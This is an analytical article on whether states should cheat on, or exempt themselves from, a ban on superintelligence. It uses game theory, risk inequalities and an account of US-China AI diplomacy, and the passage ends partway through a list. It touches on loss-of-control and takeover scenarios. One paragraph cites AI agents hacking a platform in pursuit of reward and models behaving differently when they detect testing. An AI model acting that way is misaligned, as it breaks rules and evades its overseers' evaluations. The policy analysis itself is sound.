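# Fear of a rival's secret superintelligence program as a reason to exempt oneself from a ban or cheat on it

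## The objection and the bans it is aimed at

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want a ban, meaning an agreement between states not to develop it, either permanently or until agreed conditions are met. Their main worry is loss of control, in which a superintelligence acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. No such ban is in force as of December 2026.

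A common objection to a ban on superintelligence is that a rival could claim to comply while secretly building it, and a state that kept the agreement could then lose everything. On this view, even a small chance of a hidden program makes compliance irrational, so a prudent government should either exempt its own military from the ban or sign and cheat.

### The proposals

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Apple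 co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

The Statement demands a ban but includes no mechanism for carrying it out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone develops it soon, has drafted an international agreement that includes monitoring of AI chips and limits on research. *AI 2040: Plan A* is another proposal. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. None of these binds any government today.

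### The argument, step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers.
2. A rival might build superintelligence in secret.
3. No inspection is certain to find a hidden program.
4. The loss to a state that had complied would be total and permanent.
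5. Therefore a state should exempt its own military from the ban, or cheat on it.

Some powerful people believe in the idea of a decisive advantage. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, quoted Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". The remark is decent evidence of how the leader of a nuclear power thinks, but Putin was talking about AI in general, so it is very poor evidence that superintelligence would deliver such power. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that challenges the assumption that it would, and their own model lets the winner's advantage range from zero to winner-takes-all. The objection depends on an advantage near the top of that range.

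Whether a rival might build superintelligence in secret depends on whether it wants to as well as whether it can. Lohn (2026), testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thought that China appears to have different goals for AI than the United States does. American companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost, and aim to build AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. If Lohn is right, China is less eager for superintelligence than American debate tends to assume. But Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This public announcement by a company is evidence of ambition, but not of a secret state program.

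Hardly anyone disputes that inspection is uncertain, and states have signed many arms-control treaties without certain inspection. The uncertainty becomes alarming only when combined with the claim that a single failure would mean total and permanent defeat, because then even an inspectorate that catches nearly every violator can look inadequate.

That claim about the loss conflates two different disasters. In one, the rival builds a superintelligence, keeps control of it and dominates everyone else. In the other, the rival loses control of it and is destroyed along with everyone else. Roussel and colleagues therefore class the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence as public, meaning that it threatens both the developer and its rival. They also allow for a milder outcome than the objection does, in which the race ends safely and the losing state might still share some of the benefits.

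Even if all the objection's premises are true, they do not by themselves justify exempting oneself from a ban or cheating on it. That conclusion also requires that a program of one's own would reduce the danger by more than it adds. A second superintelligence project might deter or match a rival's, but it would also be a second place where control could fail and would give the rival a reason to speed up. People who raise the objection tend to skip this step, though much of the dispute is about it.

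### Who makes the argument

The most common version of the objection is about a rival that openly keeps developing AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, replied to the Statement by citing Alibaba's plans. In a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote, it warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, made nearly the same reply to the Sanders–Casar bill: "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the ground that slowing down would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026).

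This is an argument against stopping alone. A ban that also bound China would answer it, at least on paper, so the objection to such a ban has to be about secret cheating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that objection in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner argued that once both governments take superintelligence seriously, each will see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently. Any arms-control deal would then be unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. MIRI's researchers hear a cruder version from critics of their draft, who say that "China always breaks its word" and would sign, start a covert project and never get caught.

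Someone can share most of these fears and still want a deal. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Beall (2025) wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, and to put AI in the hands of American soldiers within days instead of years. But he also said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that an agreement with Beijing might be possible with appropriate verification. Beall and Aschenbrenner disagree mostly about verification, and much less about what China wants.

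### An open exemption and secret cheating

The think tanks and Trump recommend having no ban, rather than cheating on one. A government with the same fears might draw the two conclusions in step 5 once a ban is under negotiation or already in force. Those conclusions differ enough to need separate answers.

An open exemption is written into the agreement, so using it breaks no promise. A government says before signing that the ban will cover companies and universities but not its own armed forces. But its rival will want the same clause, and a frightened government expects a rival's superintelligence program to be in the military. If both sides are exempt, the agreement permits the work each state fears most.

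Secret cheating means accepting the ban in full and then running a hidden program. Its attraction is that the rival remains bound, at least on paper. But the rival government can follow the same reasoning, since none of the premises is specific to one country. If the argument is sound, both governments have reason to cheat, and if both act on it, each will be running the hidden program that the other suspected. A cheater also risks discovery and whatever the other parties do in response, a risk that a state with an open exemption avoids.

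A reserve program is a more cautious idea that falls between these. A state keeps research or hardware ready so it can resume development if a rival cheats. It could declare the reserve program or conceal it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell a concealed reserve program from a hidden program.

### Three terms from game theory

Writers on this subject rely on three terms, which one example can illustrate. Two bakers on the same street are thinking of closing on Sundays. Each can close as planned or open anyway, so there are four possible outcomes. The table ranks them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for two kinds of baker.

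| Outcome for one baker | Wants the takings most | Wants the day off most |
|---|---|---|
| Both close | 3 | 4 |
| Opens while the other closes | 4 | 3 |
| Both open | 2 | 2 |
| Closes while the other opens | 1 | 1 |

Two bakers who care most about takings are in a **prisoner's dilemma**. Each does better by opening, whether the other closes (4 against 3) or opens (2 against 1). So both open and each gets 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both closed. A promise to close does not help, because each would still do better by breaking it.

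Swapping the top two ranks produces an **assurance game**, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Bakers whose first choice is the day off prefer to close if the other closes (4 against 3) and to open if the other opens (2 against 1). The game can settle with both shops shut or both open, depending on what each baker expects the other to do.

The **security dilemma** is a situation in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose the two bakers have agreed to close on Sundays and both mean it. One keeps the oven hot on Sundays, just in case. The other sees the smoke, thinks Sunday trade has started, and lights an oven too. Soon both are selling bread, though neither intended to cheat. A military exemption or a concealed reserve program is like the hot oven, because a rival can mistake the precaution for an attempt to get ahead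 and do the same.

People who raise the cheating objection usually picture a prisoner's dilemma. As Roussel and colleagues describe this view, both states might be better off with a mutual moratorium, but racing remains each one's best choice whatever the other does. They contrast it with work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who argue that the race is a trust dilemma because racing raises the risk of great-power war and of loss of control for everyone, including the winner. Roussel and colleagues think either model can be right, depending mainly on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning. Although two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement, Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

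Whether inspection is enough to secure compliance depends on which game describes the rivalry. In an assurance game, credible evidence that the rival is complying makes compliance the better choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence isn't enough, because a party does best by cheating while its rival complies. Inspection can still help there, but only if the penalties for being caught are heavy enough to make cheating worse than complying.

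### What the governments have agreed

Actual diplomacy is far from any of this, and its vocabulary is misleading. In late September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. When American officials now speak of "super intelligence", or "SI", they mean AI of any kind, including systems already on sale. A "super intelligence" agreement between Washington and Beijing is therefore an agreement about AI, and may have nothing to do with banning superintelligence.

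Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) judged that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, though there might be an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. On the day of the summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press report. His claim about China is hard to reconcile with The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which reported the same day that Xi was urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

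The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council published almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later the channel was still a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the talks, gave no start date or procedure for alerts in remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert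 Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He did say that the two governments plan to exchange good practice on evaluating advanced models and testing them before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a brief summary on a financial news site that does not specify them. Bessent gave a firmer account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

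A government that fears a hidden program gets very little from these arrangements. The understanding on military AI covers how armed forces use the technology but does not limit what they build. An alert channel carries only what each side chooses to send, and a state hiding a superintelligence program would not report it. The United States is still relying on staying ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centers abroad, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi plan to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and the tariff truce still to settle.

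## How a small chance of a hidden program is weighed against a very large loss

People who raise the cheating objection multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. Homeowners reason the same way when they buy fire insurance. Their house will probably never burn, but a fire would cost them far more than the premiums.

A fair comparison has to count two problems with using a secret superintelligence program as insurance against a rival's. The program might not protect the state, since the rival could still get there first. It could also cause a loss as large as the one it was meant to prevent, if the state lost control of what it built.

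### The inequality

Three probabilities are enough for a first version:

- **p** is the chance that a rival succeeds in secret if the state complies with the ban.
- **p′** is the chance that the rival still succeeds first if the state cheats too.
- **r** is the chance that the state's own program ends in loss of control, in the cases where the rival does not get there first.

Suppose the state thinks all these outcomes are equally bad and simply wants to avoid ruin. If it complies, its chance of ruin is p. If it cheats, ruin can come in two ways. The rival may win anyway, with probability p′. Or the rival may not win, with probability 1 − p′, and then the state's own program goes wrong with probability r. Cheating is therefore better only when

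p > p′ + (1 − p′)r

The size of the loss multiplies both sides of this expression equally, so it cancels, and calling the loss "total" or "infinite" doesn't change the result. The comparison with insurance fails because a homeowner's premium is small relative to the value of the house, while a secret superintelligence program risks the same loss it is meant to protect against.

The right-hand side can also never be smaller than r, so cheating can be the better choice only if a rival is more likely to succeed than the state's own program is to go wrong. A state that puts the chance of a rival's success at 1% cannot justify a program with a 10% risk of its own, even if that program would remove the rival's threat completely, because it would be replacing a 1% chance of ruin with a 10% chance.

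### Worked numbers

The more a government fears a rival's program, the greater the risk it can justify taking to build superintelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident it can control it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead. That would end in either loss of control or a decisive Chinese advantage, which the American government in the example considers equally bad. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they accept that a government concerned above all with its own survival would go ahead, because building carries a 10% risk and holding back carries a 20% risk.

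Their example leaves out p′, which is reasonable for a state that is about to finish. But a state that starts a secret program because it suspects a rival already has one may well be behind. The table keeps their 20% and 10% for the first three rows and then varies the other numbers.

| Rival's chance if the state complies (p) | Rival's chance if it cheats (p′) | Risk from its own program (r) | Total risk if it cheats | Better choice |
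|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% | Cheat |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | Cheat |
| 20% | 15% | 10% | 23.5% | Comply |
| 20% | 15% | 1% | 15.9% | Cheat |
| 1% | 0% | 10% | 10% | Comply |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | Cheat |

In the second row, the total risk is 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%, or 14.5%. In the third, it is 15% plus a tenth of the remaining 85%, or 23.5%. The two rows differ only in how much the state's program lowers the rival's chance of success. With Katzke and Futerman's figures, the program breaks even at a p′ of about 11%, so it has to cut the rival's chance nearly in half to justify its own risk.

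That would be difficult for a program that must itself stay hidden. If the two secret programs are evenly matched, the cheater wins half the time and p′ is 10%. The total risk is then 19%, compared with 20% for complying. This one-point advantage would disappear if the state had slightly overestimated its own engineers.

Cheating could also make the rival more likely to succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country which holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks.) A country that races can convince its opponent that racing is necessary, or that mutual restraint was never feasible. A perfectly concealed program would not have this effect, but if the rival discovers or merely suspects the program, p′ may be higher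 than p. Cheating is then worse even for a state that is certain it can control what it builds.

The case for cheating is overwhelming at the other extreme, where the rival is almost certain to build. If p is 90% and cheating halves it, a program with a 10% risk of its own brings the total risk down to 50.5%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race whatever happens, and answer instead that no real opponent is certain to. That seems right about a rival bound by an inspected ban, but their paper offers little to change the mind of someone who starts out nearly certain that the rival will build.

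### Confidence in control

A small chance that the rival is cheating makes compliance irrational only if r is even smaller. If r is zero, the inequality reduces to p > p′, so any program that lowers the rival's chance at all is worth having. A state can then justify cheating by pointing to a 1% chance that the rival has a hidden program, or even a one-in-a-million chance.

A small chance of a hidden program justifies cheating only if the government is extremely confident in its own program. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that a rival has a secret program, and the two programs would be evenly matched, so that cheating lowers the rival's chance of getting superintelligence first to 0.5%. Cheating is then better only if it is more than about 99.5% sure that a superintelligence built in secret, by people working against an unseen competitor, would do what the government wanted.

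The evidence does not yield a figure for r, but it makes a figure below 0.5% hard to defend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043. For more recent evidence, they point to investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they can.

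Secrecy would probably raise r. The managers of a hidden program could not consult outside safety researchers, publish their methods for criticism or hire openly, and they would have a reason to hurry. If two rivals ran hidden programs, each unsure of the other's progress, the situation would have most of the features of a race. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time and money from safety research and to make cooperation on it much harder.

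Loss of control is only one way a state's own program could ruin it, and Katzke and Futerman describe two more. A rival that found the program might attack it before completion, risking a war between nuclear powers. And the few officials or executives in charge of a working superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup far easier. Subjugation by a few compatriots is presumably almost as ruinous as subjugation by foreigners. So r should include the risks of both war and a coup. With a p of 20% and a p′ of 5%, cheating stops being worthwhile once r reaches about 16%, so another six percentage points from these two risks together would reverse the result in the second row of the table.

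### When one disaster is worse than another

Many people do not see subjugation and shared ruin as equally bad, though the state has treated them that way so far. Katzke and Futerman recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Some Cold War Americans took the opposite view and said "Better dead than Red". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

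A single weight is enough to bring these preferences into the sum. Let loss of control count as 1 and subjugation as s. Suppose that the rival's program has the same 10% chance of going wrong as the state's own. A success for the rival then costs 0.9s + 0.1 on average, and cheating is better only when

(p − p′)(0.9s + 0.1) > (1 − p′)r

With a p of 20%, a p′ of 5% and an r of 10%, cheating was the better choice when the two disasters counted equally. With the same probabilities, complying is better if s is below about 0.59. A government that thinks living under a rival's domination would be half as bad as extinction should therefore comply. Compton would have used a value of s far below one half.

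A state that believes "better dead than Red" has more reason to cheat. In the row where p′ was 15% and complying won, cheating wins once s exceeds about 1.8. But the objection relies on small fears, and these require a much more extreme preference. A state with a 1% fear and a 10% risk from its own program would have to think foreign domination more than 11 times as bad as the death of everyone, including its own citizens (s > 11), even on the generous assumption that the program removes the rival's threat entirely.

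Governments rarely state preferences like these, and some political theorists doubt that they are coherent. Katzke and Futerman quote Nathan Sears, who argued that a threat to humanity is also a threat to national survival, since no nation can outlive humanity. They agree, but their example shows why a government might gamble anyway. A state that wants only to survive is indifferent between the two disasters, so it chooses the option with the lower combined risk.

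### Would the loss be total?

The weight s also depends on facts about the world, such as whether a rival with a controlled superintelligence could dominate everyone else. It might not be able to, in which case the loss from complying would be serious but not total.

Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for a decisive advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a very rapid or sudden increase in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or see it coming and interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

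Writers who expect superintelligence to give a country a decisive advantage usually expect AI to speed up its own development. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress could accelerate sharply, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the weapons people expect to follow, including billions of drones, new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could completely disable a country's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner thought the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a country with sole possession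 of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI development as a series of capability levels. A decisive advantage may require a lead of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15, though people who favor racing seem to assume that at some point a lead of one level is enough. A large lead is hard to open because followers can copy or steal what the leader has built. In 2025, AI companies generally stood at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means safety from the top-priority operations of well-resourced states. A country falling too far behind could also resort to sabotage or missile strikes on data centers.

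These doubts, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raised about an open race, are weaker against a hidden program. If one state complies with a ban while a rival continues in secret, the rival can move from level 15 to level 30 without a sudden leap while the complying state stays where it is. Other states can't steal from or bomb a program they haven't found. Katzke and Futerman grant that gradual progress could bring a decisive advantage if a single state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this unlikely because others would notice. Under a ban, most of the case against a sudden leap therefore depends on detection, because slow progress is reassuring only if it gives inspectors and spies time to find the program.

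*Doubts about defeating nuclear deterrence.* The second condition depends less on detection and has faced more searching criticism. The political scientist James Fearon makes much of this criticism in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

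A superintelligence could undo this only by making possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defense against retaliation. A first strike would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Fearon stresses that such an attack consists of thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each one works 99.9% of the time, the whole plan works only about 37% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, since real planners would add backups, but one surviving submarine could be enough to destroy several cities. The defender can also make the attack harder with cheap decoys.

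A perfect defense looks no easier. Missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could find other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Fearon also considers whether a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes. He adds that a new weapon design is useless until factories build it and soldiers learn to use it, which takes time however clever the designer is.

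The first of two good replies is that the defender may not have enough time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that modifying strategic defenses generally takes a very long time, so if AI greatly accelerated science, a country might be unable to fix its weaknesses as fast as an adversary found them. This is a particular problem for a state that does not know it is in a contest, because many of Fearon's countermeasures are responses to a threat the government has already recognized. However, *Preserving security* also notes that the United States has designed, but never deployed, other options that do not share the present deterrent's weaknesses.

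The second reply is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They criticize Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because it is hard to define. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, they argue, and biological warfare still turned out to be a real danger. Fearon grants that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. But he argues that if we can imagine the machine having any power we like, racing to get it first makes little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

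Fearon's argument is the stronger one for the first months after a rival succeeds, when the new weapons would exist only as designs and the submarines would still be at sea, but it is much weaker over a decade. It also applies only to nuclear powers, so Japan or Germany could not rely on it without an ally's nuclear umbrella. The United States and China, whose rivalry dominates this debate, could rely on it most.

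This uncertainty is enough to change the result. Suppose a government thinks subjugation would be exactly as bad as extinction, but sees only an even chance that a rival's controlled superintelligence would bring it. If the other half of the cases did it little harm, s falls to 0.5. With a p of 20%, a p′ of 5% and an r of 10%, the expected loss is then 11% of total ruin from complying and 12.25% from cheating. The assumption of little harm favors complying, since an advantage short of a decisive one could still do serious damage. But the example shows that someone can take the danger of a rival's superintelligence very seriously and still not find that cheating has the lower expected loss, as the objection requires.

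A government can also lower s deliberately. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. The paper is not about a ban, but quieter submarines and better isolated command systems would reduce what a complying state could lose to a hidden program. These measures cannot end in loss of control, as the state's own hidden program could, so a frightened government has reason to buy them first.

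### Ruin for the builder too

The objection works only if the stakes are enormous and r is tiny, and it is hard to have both. Katzke and Futerman argue that assuming a decisive advantage also means assuming the conditions in which loss of control is worst and most likely. It is worst because a system that can overwhelm every army on Earth can overwhelm the one that built it. It is most likely because a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast rise in capability, which leaves almost no time to find out whether control methods that worked on weaker systems still work. Someone who expects slow progress can believe in a low r, but then has less reason to expect a sudden military leap.

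Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an AI can give a country a decisive advantage only if somebody remains in control of it. If an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely, it also makes it less likely that any country ends up dominating the others. The rival would then share more of the danger from its own hidden program.

Researchers at MIRI go further and deny that there is a prize. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would kill its owner along with everyone else. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument and calls building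 superintelligence "a race to suicide". North Korea defied international law to get nuclear weapons, but it has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die either.

If this is right, r is close to 100%, so the right-hand side of the inequality is too, and cheating is never the better choice. A rival that understood the danger would also have no reason to start a hidden program, so p would fall. The state's own leaders need only see the danger themselves to decide against cheating, but they cannot make sure that the rival's leaders see it.

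A state that fears a rival's secret program has some reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no concrete experience of it. That might make them less likely to start a war over it, but also more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control. They quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and judge that his administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. Scher concedes that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous in the way that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are. He also worries that Washington and Beijing might both keep some chips and scientists out of an agreement and start secret projects. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do.

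Yudkowsky and Soares consider a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies concedes that some state might be reckless enough to try at those odds, and that some leader may believe they are accurate. Fear of a rival has little to do with such a decision. Even without a rival, 19-to-1 odds make the gamble look worthwhile to anyone who thinks the gain from success is more than a nineteenth of the loss from ruin. The inequality leaves out the prize because the objection is about fear. A government that wants to rule the world has a different motive for cheating, and reassurance about its rival will not remove that motive.

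There is also a more formal doubt about shared ruin as a deterrent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race for AGI with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of preparing the attack. The prize that would make striking worthwhile is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

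If a strike has an even chance of success, a cost of 10, and retaliation damage of 100 if it fails, the prize must be worth at least 120 to justify it. If the damage doubles to 200, the prize must be worth at least 220. If the chance of success drops to 10% while the damage stays at 100, it must be worth at least 1,000. Retaliation deters because a state can avoid it by not striking.

In the AGI race, waiting does not keep a state safe. If the leader builds a system and loses control of it, the follower suffers the full harm too. A state that expects its rival to build anyway will face the danger whether or not it joins in, so the prospect of ruin deters it much less.

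The argument is sound for an open race, but it relies heavily on the assumption that somebody will build superintelligence. Under a ban that the rival is probably keeping, a state that waits will usually survive, and a state that cheats creates a danger that probably wouldn't have existed otherwise. The inequality covers both situations. When p is near 100%, restraint adds little safety because the rival's program already creates most of the danger, but when p is 1% or 5%, nearly all the risk in the calculation comes from the state's own program.

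A government that understands the danger therefore has a poor reason to cheat if its reason is that a rival does not. Suppose it believes that its own program would have a 90% chance of ending in disaster, and that a rival who thinks otherwise has a 50% chance of succeeding in secret. If cheating halves the rival's chance, the total risk from the two programs is 92.5%, compared with 50% if the government complies. Complying still leaves it in a bad position, with every reason to look for the rival's program, stop it or talk its leaders out of it, but building a second program would make things worse.

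One way to dissuade governments from cheating is to share what is known about control. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, and they recommend sharing solutions even with competitors. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing warnings and evidence of danger should make a hidden program less attractive. Sharing solutions, if they work, makes an accident less likely wherever someone builds, but it also lowers r for every government that is thinking of cheating. With a p of 20% and a p′ of 15%, complying is better when r is 10%, and cheating is better when r is 1%. As control improves, fear of losing it does less to deter cheating, and the ban has to depend more on keeping p low.

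## How sure a state must be that its rival complies

In the one-sided comparison, the rival's chance of success was a fixed number. But the rival also chooses whether to comply, and the state's better option can depend on what it expects the rival to do. The required confidence is the lowest probability of rival compliance at which the state does better by complying. If the required confidence is 99%, a 2% chance that the rival is cheating is enough to make cheating the better option. If it is 20%, the state should comply even if it puts the chance that the rival is cheating as high as 80%.

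### Deriving the threshold

Two quantities determine the required confidence:

- **G** is what a state gains by complying instead of cheating when its rival complies.
- **L** is what it loses by complying instead of cheating when its rival cheats.

If the rival complies with probability q, complying is better when qG is larger than (1 − q)L. Rearranging gives

required confidence = L / (L + G)

In a prisoner's dilemma, G is negative, so even certainty that the rival complies is not enough. In an assurance game, G and L are both positive, and the threshold lies between 0 and 100%. If G is positive and L is negative, complying is better whatever the rival does, so the state needs no confidence that its rival complies.

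Knowing that a rivalry is an assurance game therefore tells us very little about how sure each side must be that the other will comply. Two bakers might rank the outcomes the same way but need different levels of assurance. One who loves a free Sunday and barely notices the lost trade would close on a slim chance that the other baker will too, while a baker who only slightly prefers the free Sunday would want near certainty.

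Katzke and Futerman, who argue that the race is an assurance game, print this table of payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's payoff table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first. They write that if one player defects, the other does better to defect as well. If the row player's payoff came first, as is normal in game theory, a state facing a defector would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would do best to cooperate whatever its rival did. With the column player's payoff first, a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 2, so G is 10 − 2 = 8, L is 1 − 0 = 1, and the required confidence is 1/9, or about 11%.

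A state with these payoffs should comply with a ban even if it thinks its rival is 85% likely to be cheating. But the threshold is low because of the 10, which is illustrative, not an estimate. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, uses a stag hunt with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. With those payoffs, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival is complying.

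Katzke and Futerman also argue that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens, so inspection could be far from perfect. This is not quite right, because the threshold depends on how much worse a state does by cheating on a faithful rival. If a lone defector got 9.9 instead of 2, mutual cooperation would still be worth 10 and mutual defection 1, but the required confidence would be 91%. People who raise the cheating objection doubt that a state does worse at all by cheating on a faithful rival.

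They also suggest that two states might trust each other just because each knows the other is rational. But in an assurance game, it is rational to defect against someone who is about to defect. If each state must be 79% sure that the other will comply but is only 70% sure, both will cheat, even though both would have preferred mutual compliance.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues derive their payoffs from assumptions about the race instead of choosing them directly. Two states each decide whether to pause or race, and five quantities determine the result:

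- **Capability gap (Δ)**: how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **Winner's advantage (W)**: from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- **Cost of catastrophe (C)**: how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ)**: how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.
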